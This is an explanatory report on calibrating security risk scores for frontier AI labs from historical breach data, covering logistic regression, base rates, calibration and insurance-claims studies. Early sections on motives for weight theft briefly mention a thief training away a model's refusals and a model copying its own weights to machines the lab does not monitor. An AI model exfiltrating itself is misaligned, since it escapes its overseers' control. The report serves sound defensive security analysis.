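# Using historical breach data to calibrate security risk scores for frontier AI labs

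## What a security risk score is and what calibrating it requires

A security risk score estimates how likely an organisation is to suffer a breach, based on facts an assessor can observe. These facts, called security signals, include how quickly the organisation installs software updates and whether its employees' passwords have appeared in leaked collections. Rating firms sell such scores for ordinary companies. Frontier AI labs, which train AI models at or near the best existing capability, are harder to score because the breach that matters most for them is the theft of a trained model, and almost no such thefts are on record.

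A thief would take the model weights, the learned numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. There are billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who has a copy can run the model. Weight theft means that an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of model weights that the lab meant to keep to itself. Statisticians also use "weight" for the number that sets how much a signal counts in a score, which this report calls a signal weight.

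### Why steal model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only the much lower cost of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The report uses an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for generating text with a trained model.

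Theft also removes the lab's controls. Sella Nevo, first author on the RAND study, explained in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a lab's monitoring for abuse stops mattering once somebody else runs the model, and that a thief can train away the model's refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief could share an unrestricted version with many others, and that a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead. A stolen model loses value in a race between countries as newer ones overtake it, but Nevo worried more about misuse, and a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after better models exist.

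The financial motive for stealing model weights is weaker than the cost of training them suggests. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee says was written in a hurry, Banerjee argued that a thief who sold public access to the model could not match the developer's prices. A state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but it would have little reason to if freely downloadable models trail the best ones by a couple of months. The gap may be somewhat longer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put it at less than a year. Banerjee saw more value in a model that the lab has not yet released, provided it speeds up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee expected the weights to reveal little about the lab's methods beyond the model's architecture, but Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that weights can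 reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

Banerjee's list also includes activists who would publish the weights on principle, and the model itself, which could copy its own weights to machines the lab does not monitor.

These motives affect how well breach history applies to AI labs. If Banerjee is right about the money, criminals who break into companies for profit have less reason than states to want model weights, so the records of ordinary breaches describe a different mix of attackers from the one a lab faces. Those records also include no cases of an asset copying itself out of a company's systems.

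### Who would use a score for a lab

Insurers have the most direct use for a probability, since a premium starts from the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. AI companies already hold ordinary cyber-insurance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and agreed to bear part of it. But Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes AI-driven losses as hard to price, partly because insurers have few past claims to go on. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (a wider category than weight theft).

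Governments would use a score to check whether labs keep their security promises. Several labs have published policies that base a model's required security on how dangerous it is, and RAND argued that such policies need a shared understanding, inside and outside the lab, of how security measures translate into actual security. Investors might want to know how likely a breach is. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing names state-sponsored hackers and company insiders as possible sources of unauthorised access to Anthropic's proprietary data, including its models. Customers would use a score to compare labs' security, and labs would use it to decide which weakness to fix first.

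A ranking is enough for the customer, but not for the insurer or for a government that wants to know whether the yearly chance of theft is closer to 1% or 10%.

### From signals to a probability

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the usual tool is logistic regression, which *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) recommends for finding out what drives breaches. Its form is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

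Here $p$ is the probability of a breach within a year. Each $x$ is a signal, equal to 1 if the organisation has it and 0 if not, or a measured amount, such as the number of days the organisation takes to install an update. Each $w$ is a signal weight. The baseline $b$ is the value for an organisation with none of the signals.

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the breach happens and the chance that it does not. The equation uses log-odds because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, but a sum can fall outside that range. Log-odds can take any value, so every possible sum converts back into a valid probability.

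Suppose the baseline is −4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance. Slow patching (installing security updates late) has a signal weight of 1.4, and leaked passwords have a weight of 0.7. A firm with both gets −4.6 + 1.4 + 0.7 = −2.5. The odds are then $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.082, and the probability is 0.082/1.082, or 7.6%.

Adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying on an ordinary one. Since $e^{1.4}$ is about 4, slow patching multiplies a firm's odds of a breach by about four. This multiplier is the odds ratio, which is the odds of a breach among organisations with the signal divided by the odds among organisations without it whose other signals are the same. A signal's weight is the natural logarithm of its odds ratio. A weight of zero means the signal carries no information, and a negative weight means it is associated with fewer breaches.

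This simple form of the model uses the same multiplier everywhere, but the real effect may differ between labs. Slow patching of office laptops might matter a lot at a lab where those laptops can reach the model weights, and hardly at all at a lab where they can't.

### Where the signal weights come from

Expert judgement is one source of signal weights. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND was not seeking signal weights, but an analyst could ask a similar panel how much each signal multiplies the odds of theft. Experts know of attacks that never reached a public record, and they can consider labs directly instead of reasoning from hospitals and retailers. However, if the panel settles on a multiplier of four and the true value is two, nobody will discover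 the error until someone compares the scores with what happened.

Equal weighting is cruder and needs no data about outcomes, because the analyst just counts the warning signs. In the example above, giving both signals a weight of 1.05 would leave a firm with both signals with the same total as before, and a firm with neither would keep its place in the ranking. The only loss is that a firm with slow patching alone would tie with a firm with leaked passwords alone. Equal weighting therefore ranks organisations tolerably as long as every signal indicates higher risk and the signals differ little in strength. It does badly when several signals measure the same underlying fault, because that fault is counted several times. To turn the count into a probability, the analyst also needs a baseline from another source.

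The remaining source is past breaches. The analyst collects organisations' signals and outcomes, and a computer finds the baseline and signal weights that make the observed pattern of breaches most probable. *STRisk* (2024) reviews earlier attempts, including one that assessed an organisation's breach risk from technical data about its internet presence. Records can contradict intuition, as in a study by Sen and Borle, cited in *STRisk*, in which investment in IT security was associated with a *higher* risk of a breach. Few panels of experts would give security spending a positive signal weight, and they might be right not to, since firms that attract attackers may also spend more on defence.

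Building a risk score requires knowing the size of each signal weight. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* suggests using statistical significance to pick out the factors that matter, but this is the wrong test for building a score because it only concerns whether a signal weight differs from zero. A trivial weight will pass the test if enough breaches are on record, and a large one can fail if there are few.

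### A thousand firms

The base rate is the share of comparable organisations that suffer an event, such as a breach, in a year. If 20 of 1,000 firms suffer a breach in one year, the base rate is 2%. If 200 of those firms patch slowly and account for 10 of the breaches, their rate is 5%. The other 800 firms account for the other 10 breaches, a rate of 1.25%. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second, which is 4.

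The odds ratio is (10/190) ÷ (10/790), or 4.16. If slow patching were the only signal, logistic regression would give it a weight of 1.43, the logarithm of the odds ratio, with a baseline of −4.37. The relative risk and the odds ratio are close here because breaches are rare. With breach rates of 50% and 20%, the relative risk would be 2.5 and the odds ratio 4. An analyst who uses the logarithm of a published relative risk as a signal weight therefore makes a small error for rare events and a serious one for common events.

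A fuller score, based on many signals, could sort the same 1,000 firms into three bands. Two versions of that score could use the same bands but assign them different probabilities.

| Band | Firms | Breaches | Observed rate | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 12 | 12% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Middle | 200 | 6 | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Low | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.029% |

Discrimination is how well a score ranks firms that later suffer a breach above those that do not. It is measured by how often a randomly chosen firm from the first group scores higher than one from the second, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. Both versions of the score get 85% because they rank the firms in the same order, and the measure depends only on that order.

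A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Twenty breaches occur in the year, as Version A implies. Version B implies only two and understates the risk tenfold in every band, an error that checking the ranking would not reveal. An insurer that promised each high-band firm $10 million after a breach should expect to pay $1.2 million per firm per year, but would expect to pay only $120,000 if it relied on Version B.

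Version B does not require a blunder over the signals. An analyst could arrive at it by fitting a score to records from which nine breaches in ten were missing at random. The signal weights would come out about right, and nearly all of the error would sit in the baseline, too low by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. (The reverse failure exists too. A score of 2% for every firm gets the total exactly right and is no help in telling firms apart.)

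For labs, an error in the baseline is more worrying. Slow patching could conceivably multiply the odds of an incident by about four at an AI lab, as it does at the imaginary firms. There is much less reason to expect the baseline to carry over, because labs face different attackers and the event being predicted is weight theft rather than any breach.

### Too few thefts to fit

Even the signal weight of 1.43 is shakier than it looks. The standard error of a log odds ratio is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts behind it:

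$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{190}+\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{790}} \approx 0.45$$

That gives a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 2.32, so slow patching might multiply the odds of a breach by anywhere from 1.7 to 10. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the two counts of 10 breaches. Adding thousands more firms that suffered no breach would barely narrow the interval, and halving it would take about four times as many breaches. This interval is for a single signal, and a score with a dozen signals needs a dozen weights estimated from the same 20 breaches.

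Observing ten labs for ten years would yield 100 lab-years of data. If weight theft occurred in 2% of them, the analyst would have two events, far too few to estimate even one signal weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Whether a leak counts depends on how the analyst defines the event. If leaks are excluded, the two tens in the formula become zeros and the odds ratio is undefined.

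## How well security signals have predicted breaches at ordinary firms

Ordinary firms, unlike AI labs, have suffered enough breaches for an analyst to estimate how much weight to give each security signal. Academics have studied publicly reported incidents, and insurance brokers have compared their clients' claims with the ratings that security companies sell. Both groups found that facts visible from outside a firm help somewhat to predict whether it will be breached. The academics' results look much stronger, probably partly because the two groups used different firms for comparison.

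### A forecast from outside the network

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast breaches without the organisations' help in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Five recorded misconfigurations, such as the share of its website certificates that browsers would not trust. Another 180 were daily counts of the organisation's internet addresses on public blacklists, covering 60 days for each of three kinds of abuse. Blacklist operators record addresses that send spam, host phishing pages or scan other networks, often because a machine is infected. A further 72 measurements summarised patterns in those counts, such as how long periods of heavy blacklisting lasted. The last was the size of the network.

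The study measured outcomes using more than 1,000 incident reports from August 2013 to December 2014. Roughly 700 came from Verizon's public VERIS Community Database, 300 from the blog Hackmageddon and 150 from the Web Hacking Incidents Database. The study excluded physical theft and deliberate misuse by employees, so its results don't apply to insiders. It sampled organisations without an incident at random from 2.9 million networks in the internet's address registries.

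The model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines them into one score between 0 and 1. An analyst picks a threshold and flags every organisation that scores above it. Liu and colleagues trained the forest on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. A random split would have let the model use a breach in November to predict one from the preceding March.

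With all three collections combined, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident (the true positive rate) and 10% of those that did not (the false positive rate). With a stricter threshold, it flagged 88% and 4% respectively. On the VERIS incidents, forecasts up to a year ahead did about as well as forecasts one month ahead.

Misconfigurations contributed most to the full model, but a model that used only them performed worst of the single-category models. The best single category was the 72 summaries of an organisation's bad periods over time. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and processes change more slowly than the threats it faces, so a history of slow clean-up remains informative for longer. If that's right, a score should include how an organisation responds to problems over time as well as its condition on a given day.

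### What a flag is worth

A true positive rate of 90% does not mean that a flagged firm has a 90% chance of a breach. Suppose the base rate is 2.35% a year, as in Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, a 2022 study of insured firms. Of 10,000 firms, 235 will have a breach, and the model flags 212 of them. It also flags 977 of the other 9,765. The chance that a flagged firm has a breach is therefore

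$$\frac{212}{212+977} \approx 18\%$$

More than four in five flagged firms have no breach during the year. The flag is still informative, because an unflagged firm's chance of a breach is only about 0.27%.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A flag multiplies a firm's odds of a breach by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which here is 90/10, or 9. Odds of 0.024 become 0.217, which is again a probability of 18%. The multiplier is the same at any base rate, so the probability after a flag is higher when the base rate is higher.

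The base rate in Liu and colleagues' own data was far lower. If 1,000 of 2.9 million networks are victims, the model flags 900 of them along with about 290,000 others, and a flagged network has a 0.3% chance of being a victim. The stricter threshold raises the two answers to 35% and 0.75%. (Some of the 290,000 will have had breaches that nobody reported, so 0.3% is too low by an unknown amount.)

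An analyst also cannot read a breach probability directly off the forest's score. Liu and colleagues trained it on roughly equal numbers of victims and non-victims, because a model trained on all 2.9 million networks would have labelled every one safe and been more than 99% accurate. The forest's scores therefore reflect a breach rate of about 50%. Even if a score of 0.85 were exactly right at that rate, it would correspond to a probability of about 12% at a base rate of 2.35%. The study is good evidence about how well the forest separates victims from non-victims, but an analyst who wants calibrated probabilities has to supply the base rate.

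### Sixteen cases of espionage

Labs worry more than ordinary firms do about attacks by states, but the incident reports contain little about them. Of the roughly 700 VERIS incidents, 368 were attacks on web applications and 16 were espionage. Splitting those 16 by date would leave about eight to train a model on and eight to test it on. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate model for web application incidents, and it did about as well as their general model. They had too few cases of most other types to do the same.

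"Cloudy with a Chance of Breach" (Liu et al., 2015) states that its method is "not aimed at predicting highly targeted attacks motivated by geo-political reasons", and gives the breach of Sony Pictures as an example. Its results represent "more the likelihood of an organization falling victim provided it is being targeted". They therefore don't estimate the chance that a capable state attacks at all, which could be the largest factor in a frontier AI lab's risk.

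The model scored Sony at 0.90, above the example threshold of 0.85. About one in ten randomly chosen networks also scored above the threshold, so one hit is weak evidence that the method works on espionage. Liu and colleagues counted four of the five top breaches of 2014 as hits. The fifth, at the retailer Target, scored 0.84, just below the threshold. One of the four hits was JP Morgan, but the score they plotted for it belongs to a hosting company that the bank used.

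Two authors list QuadMetrics, a company, as an affiliation, and the paper proposes commercial uses for the method in insurance and vetting suppliers. But the incident collections were public and the authors describe their procedure in detail, so an outsider could repeat much of the work.

### Ratings against insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid some of the weakness of public reports, because a firm has to tell its insurer about an incident to get paid. Marsh McLennan, which owns one of the largest insurance brokers, used claims to test the ratings of Bitsight, a company that assesses organisations' security from outside. It matched the ratings to about 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber-insurance through it, many for more than one year, which gave almost 16,000 firm-years between 2018 and 2021. Marsh McLennan took each rating from the start of the year and counted the incidents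 that followed. An incident was a malicious attack that led to a claim or a notification to the insurer. The incident rate was the 2.35% used above.

Organisations rated 700 to 750 were 1.1 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or higher. The relative risk was 1.5 for ratings of 650 to 700, 3.2 for 500 to 650, and 4.8 for 300 to 500. Differences in rating therefore matter mostly at the bottom of the scale, and a customer choosing between suppliers rated 710 and 790 learns almost nothing from the difference.

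The worst band's yearly incident rate was at most 11.3%, because it was 4.8 times the best band's rate, which can't be above the average of 2.35%. Even the worst-rated firms therefore had at least an 88% chance of a year without a recorded incident.

For single signals, such as patching speed or infected machines, the highest relative risks were between 2 and 5. The raw figures sometimes fell as a firm's grade got worse. Marsh McLennan attributed this to chance, and its main results often average neighbouring grades together. This is a reasonable way to handle noise, but it creates part of the smooth rise in risk from grade A to grade F, so an analyst shouldn't take a separate signal weight from each grade.

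### How a significant correlation can be weak

Marsh McLennan ranked the signals by their rank-biserial correlation with incidents. To calculate it, take every possible pair of one firm-year with an incident and one without. The correlation is the share of pairs in which the firm with the incident had the better grade, minus the share in which it had the worse one. A useful signal gives a negative number, and −1 would be perfect. If $D$ is discrimination, the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly, then

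$$r = 1 - 2D$$

A score that ranks 85% of pairs correctly has a correlation of −0.70, and one that ranks at random has a correlation of 0.

Fourteen of Bitsight's measures had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. With $m$ firm-years that had an incident and $n$ that did not, a useless signal's correlation varies around zero with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{3mn}}$$

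The study had roughly 375 firm-years with an incident and 15,600 without, so the standard error is about 0.03. A correlation of −0.07 would be clearly significant, even though the signal would rank only 53.5% of pairs correctly. Because even a weak signal can be statistically significant in a study this large, a list of significant signals would not show how strong they are. The relative risks show that Bitsight's better signals were stronger than significance alone requires.

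The result that matters most for anyone building a score is that Bitsight's overall rating came only fifth. Patching speed, out-of-date desktop software, unwanted programs on company machines and out-of-date mobile software each had a stronger correlation with incidents than the rating that combines them with everything else. A combination fitted to these incidents should do at least as well on them as its best ingredient, because the fit could always put all its weight there. Marsh McLennan explained that the most informative signals counted for less in the rating than others did, and that Bitsight planned to change this. So an established rating, in wide commercial use, had signal weights that did not match the record of incidents. (The exact order of the leading signals may owe something to luck, given the size of the standard error.)

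Bitsight supplied data on 365,000 organisations, and Marsh McLennan supplied the incidents without showing them to Bitsight. In its press release, Bitsight (2022) called the study independent and said that Marsh McLennan had chosen the method. But eleven months earlier, Bitsight (2021) had announced a collaboration in which the same Marsh McLennan analytics centre would use its ratings. Both companies gain from a positive result, because Bitsight sells ratings and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and advice that draw on them. They might not have published a null result, though they did publish the fifth-place result, which is awkward for a rating company.

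### The same broker and a second rating company

Marsh McLennan also ran a study with Bitsight's competitor SecurityScorecard. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* covers about 12,000 organisations and incidents from 2019 to 2021. The incident rate was 3.1%, although the study's figures by revenue imply about 3.9%. The study defined incidents more broadly, including accidents and "notices of circumstance", in which a firm warns its insurer of something that might lead to a claim.

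The method was again the rank-biserial correlation, with wider confidence intervals to allow for testing many signals at once. Seven signals were statistically significant. Endpoint security ranked first, followed by patching speed, a ransomware score, network security, the health of the firm's domain-name settings, the reputation of its internet addresses, and a mixed score for other faults. SecurityScorecard called the results "extremely positive" and evidence of strong predictive power. But with roughly 370 incidents, the correlation needed for significance was about as low as in the Bitsight study.

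The two studies agree more than their rankings suggest. SecurityScorecard bases its endpoint score on the operating systems and browsers that a firm's machines use. This is close to Bitsight's desktop software category, which ranked second in its study, behind patching. Both studies therefore support treating old software as a warning sign, so an analyst can have some confidence that the signal isn't a quirk of one company's scanner.

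The second study only partially replicates the first, because both drew their incidents from Marsh McLennan's clients in overlapping years. If clients that patch slowly are, for some reason, more likely to file insurance claims, both studies would show the same false link between slow patching and incidents.

### Which signals rank highest across studies

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, gathered 18 studies of this kind, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They extracted 128 variables, each with a coefficient for its relationship to some security outcome. The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar variables and looked for those that consistently ranked near the top.

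Among the signals, attack surface ranked first and patching speed second. Attack surface is everything an attacker could try to get in through, such as internet-facing machines and the services they run. In a 2023 questionnaire study by Marsh, firms that did not "harden" their systems (by removing unneeded services, for example) were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as firms that did. The next largest ratio in that study was 2.92, for tight control of administrator accounts.

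A firm's attack surface depends partly on its size. Woods and Seymour describe a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. A large lab can reduce its attack surface by closing unneeded services, but not to the level of a small firm.

A ranking like this can help in choosing signals, but it doesn't show how much weight to give each one. Woods and Seymour compared relative effect sizes but did not pool them into one number per signal, because "attack surface" meant a questionnaire answer in one study and a count of open services in another. They also warn that researchers have mostly studied what scans can detect. Few studies cover monitoring or access controls inside a network, and a lab would rely heavily on both to protect its model weights. A signal may rank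 low, or be missing from the ranking, just because nobody has measured it well.

Their account of the Bitsight study appears to contain an error. They report that patching speed was the second strongest predictor, behind Bitsight's overall rating, but Marsh McLennan's paper ranks patching first and the overall rating fifth. Stone also writes that patching "ranked number one" in *New Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Bitsight Analytics and Cybersecurity Incidents*, a post on Bitsight's own site.

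The likely cause is a short Bitsight summary, *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, which has the title that Woods and Seymour cite. Its numbered list puts the overall rating first and patching second. The other 13 entries follow the order in Marsh McLennan's paper, so whoever made the list seems to have put Bitsight's main product at the top and kept the rest in order. The summary's text, though, says that patching had the strongest correlation.

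The correction slightly strengthens the case for patching but weakens the case for relying on a ready-made overall score. In the 2022 study, the combined rating did worse than four of its parts. Woods and Seymour have other evidence for their conclusion that combining indicators improves prediction, including a separate Bitsight study of ransomware.

### What the signals add to size

Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), a larger claims study, suggests a different view of patching. Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), combined Bitsight's data with more than 1,000 claims among 62,000 companies in 67 countries. It used a machine-learning model that can analyze many signals together, whereas Marsh McLennan tested them one at a time.

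The 20% of companies whose security looked worst from outside were 3.17 times as likely to make an insurance claim as the 20% whose security looked best. When the model also included each company's industry, revenue, location and insurance limit, the ratio rose to 6.93. Revenue was the strongest predictor, followed by the number of internet addresses, which had surprisingly little correlation with revenue.

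Patching was the most useful of Bitsight's traditional security grades, but it appears thirteenth of 16 in a chart that also includes a company's size, its country and the outside services it depends on. Gallagher Re found that nearly every signal predicts claims somewhat on its own, but many add nothing once the others are in the model because they overlap. The company's earlier slides, Gallagher (2022), reported that only a small share of the scanned data added predictive value. An analyst who weighted all 13 signals by their relative risks in the Bitsight study would count the same weakness many times.

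As in the Bitsight study, the best 80% of companies were hard to tell apart. Companies with excellent outward-facing security made about as many claims as those with good security. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to score AI labs, because labs with large security budgets may well all fall within that 80%, where the signals don't predict claims well.

The most useful signals also depended on the kind of incident. Patching was the strongest signal for ransomware. For business email compromise, in which a criminal uses email to trick a firm into making a payment, the two strongest signals were settings that help prove an email is genuine. Marsh McLennan similarly found that a firm's encryption settings correlated less strongly with incidents in general than Bitsight had found for ransomware alone. None of the studies covered here estimates signal weights for a state stealing a company's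 most valuable files, and there is little reason to expect those weights to match the ones for ransomware.

The importance of individual signals also changed between Gallagher Re's 2022 and 2024 studies. Signals related to remote work, such as mobile app security, became more important, and those related to office networks became less so.

At every level of revenue, companies were more likely to make a claim if Bitsight had checked their list of internet addresses by hand than if the list was automated, although this difference has nothing directly to do with security. Perhaps Bitsight's staff check the companies that customers ask about most, or a manual check finds more machines. In either case, the signal partly reflects how much attention Bitsight has paid to a company, and frontier AI labs get a lot of attention.

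Gallagher Re sells tools and advice based on such data, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Like Marsh McLennan, it did not share its claims data with Bitsight.

### Why the academic results look stronger

At a base rate of 2.35%, the networks that Liu and colleagues flagged were about 67 times as likely to have an incident as the unflagged ones. The brokers' studies found ratios of 3 to 7 between the worst and best groups. These ratios are hard to compare because the studies grouped organisations so differently, but measures of discrimination also suggest that security signals are predictive. Liu and colleagues' true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 10% imply discrimination of about 90% or more. *STRisk*, which studied 795 hacking incidents and more than 3,800 US organisations, reached over 98% when it added signals from Twitter to the technical ones.

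Gallagher Re measured its models with the Gini coefficient, where 100% is a perfect ranking, and plotted the results on a scale that stops at 50%. If this is the usual Gini coefficient for a binary outcome, it equals $2D - 1$, where $D$ is discrimination, so 50% corresponds to discrimination of 75%.

The choice of non-victims probably explains some of this. Liu and colleagues and the *STRisk* team both drew them at random from address registries. Organisations whose breaches appear in a public database tend to be well known, while a random registry entry may be a small network whose breach would go unreported. A model can do well by separating well-known organisations from obscure ones. The Twitter signals would be especially useful for this, since they include an organisation's popularity. A broker compares insured firms with other insured firms, which is a harder test and closer to the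 one a score for labs would have to pass.

Shared hosting may add to the effect. For example, attackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, which was on the network of the hosting company Linode, so Liu and colleagues treated Linode's whole network as the victim. A hosting company's network has far more machines and customers than a city's, so it has more chances to appear on a blacklist. The researchers knew this and removed duplicate entries for hosting companies, but they kept such cases because they would otherwise have had too few incidents.

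Private incident records can help with the reporting problem. Förstel's 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Network intrusion prediction model using external data*, combined outside scans with incident data from a company that manages security for other firms. Its random forest model predicted intrusions with 92% accuracy, but accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is hard to interpret without the base rate. So few networks in Liu and colleagues' data had incidents that a model labeling every network safe would be well over 92% accurate.

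Gallagher Re tested models on data from five unnamed rating companies and found that several performed well. The companies may still disagree about particular firms, because two scores can be equally good overall at separating firms that are breached from those that aren't, yet rank individual firms differently. If they do, a lab's estimated risk would depend on which company's score the analyst used.

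### The base rate in recent claims

Newer claims data are mainly relevant to the baseline. NetDiligence (2025), a cyber-risk services company, analysed 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024. Claims can be used to estimate what a breach costs, but they can't give a base rate or a relative risk unless somebody also counts the firms that made no claim.

The insurer Chubb (2026) reported how often its US clients made claims from 2020 to 2025. Claim frequency fell sharply between 2020 and 2022 for businesses of all sizes, which Chubb credited to its clients' better security. Better security may explain the fall, but so could a drop in attacks. An analyst fitting a risk score needs to know which it was, because a drop in attacks would call for a lower baseline, while better security would already show up in the signals.

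The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) shows that the whole US market had 4,368,614 policies in force in 2024 and nearly 50,000 claims, or about 1.1 claims per 100 policies. The rates so far compare as follows.

| Source | What counts as an event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityScorecard | Attacks, accidents and precautionary notices | 3.1 per 100 organisations |
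| Marsh McLennan | Malicious attacks that led to a claim or notification | 2.35 per 100 firm-years |
| Gallagher Re | Claims above a set size | At least 1.6 per 100 companies |
| NAIC | Claims in 2024 | About 1.1 per 100 policies |

The table allows only a rough comparison because the units differ. Still, the highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, and all four describe ordinary organisations, mostly or entirely insured ones. The same firm, flagged by the same model from Liu and colleagues, has about a 9% chance of an event in the year at the NAIC's rate and 18% at the Marsh McLennan rate.

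The average claim rate also changes quickly. The NAIC's count of claims rose almost 40% in 2024, while the number of policies hardly changed. A score that was perfectly calibrated to 2023 would have understated the average risk in 2024 by nearly 30%, even if it ranked firms as well as before.

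## Why a measured correlation can give the wrong signal weight

A firm that patches slowly may also differ from one that patches quickly in its size, its budget and how attractive it is to attackers. A relative risk compares the two groups without adjusting for these differences, so it includes their effects too. The resulting signal weight may be too large or too small, or may even have the wrong sign, in which case good security raises the risk score.

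### Firms buy security after a breach

A firm that suffers a breach in March may buy new defences in April. If a researcher surveys firms in December, that firm reports both a breach and strong defences, while a firm that had no breach and bought nothing reports neither. Across many such firms, defences would appear to cause breaches.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues) reports this pattern in a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of security directives Israel's National Cyber Directorate had issued in June 2017. Each firm stated which of 20 precautions it took and whether it had handled a cyber attack in the previous 12 months. The average firm took 15 precautions, and 46% of firms had handled an attack.

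The researchers chose six basic precautions: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. In an ordinary regression that controlled for revenue, staff numbers, industry and internet use, firms with all six were 9.5 percentage points *more* likely to have had an incident.

To get around the timing problem, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which here means a fact about a firm that is related to its precautions but has no other connection to whether it suffers an incident. Their instrument was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 directives, and 384 firms said they had. Those firms had probably adopted their precautions well before the 12 months the survey asked about, so the incidents in those months can't have been the reason.

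After adjustment for the firms' other characteristics, full implementers were 15.4 points more likely to have all six precautions. The published estimates also imply that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. If the extra precautions account for all of that reduction, the effect of having all six is

$$\frac{-5.8}{15.4} \approx -0.38$$

or a fall of 38 points. For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue, sell online and use cloud services, this takes the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. At the survey's average incident rate, the ordinary regression implies a signal weight of about +0.4 for the six precautions, and the instrument implies about −1.7.

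The sign of the second estimate is more trustworthy than its size. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5, and its p-value is 0.09. The model is also linear, so it subtracts the same 38 points from every firm. A firm with none of the listed risk factors starts at 26%, so subtracting 38 points would give it a negative probability.

The survey also defines an incident broadly. It includes failed attempts that a firm's security staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The fall from 80% to 42% therefore reflects attacks that needed handling, and successful breaches may have fallen by more or less.

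The instrument may not be independent of attacks either. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the directives because of an incident. They argue that this would make their estimate too small.

Another problem could make the estimated benefit of the six precautions too large. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance and assume that vigilance prevents incidents only through the precautions a firm adopts. But a vigilant firm may also configure the same tools better or respond to alerts faster. Among firms with all six precautions, 47% of full implementers had an incident, compared with 65% of the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, but better use of the same tools would produce it too. The estimated benefit of the precautions would then include some of the benefits of good management.

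Where records include dates, a simpler remedy is to separate security measured before a breach from security measured afterwards. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of US hospitals by Angst and others that found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security. Kwon and Johnson separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested first were less likely to have a later breach. Marsh McLennan's study of Bitsight ratings partly avoids the problem because it took each rating at the start of the year. Earlier breaches could still affect the result, since a firm breached in 2018 may have better security in 2019 and still be attacked more often than most.

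### Big and attractive firms have more of both

Large, valuable firms can afford more security but also attract more attackers. In the Israeli survey, more than 80% of the large, high-revenue firms with a strong internet presence had handled an attack, compared with 20% of small, low-revenue firms without that presence. According to Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, financial firms also suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls.

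A signal's measured correlation with breaches can even have the wrong sign. If attackers prefer some firms and those firms invest more in defence, strong security can correlate with more breaches, even if it halves the risk of a breach at every firm.

| Firms | Breaches with strong security | Breaches with weak security |
|---|---|---|
| Sought-after | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Others | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
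| All | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row gets a relative risk of 1.17 for strong security and a signal weight of about +0.16. The right weight within each group is about −0.7. Adding a signal for whether a firm is sought-after to the regression would fix the problem, but attackers' preferences are much harder to measure than a firm's size.

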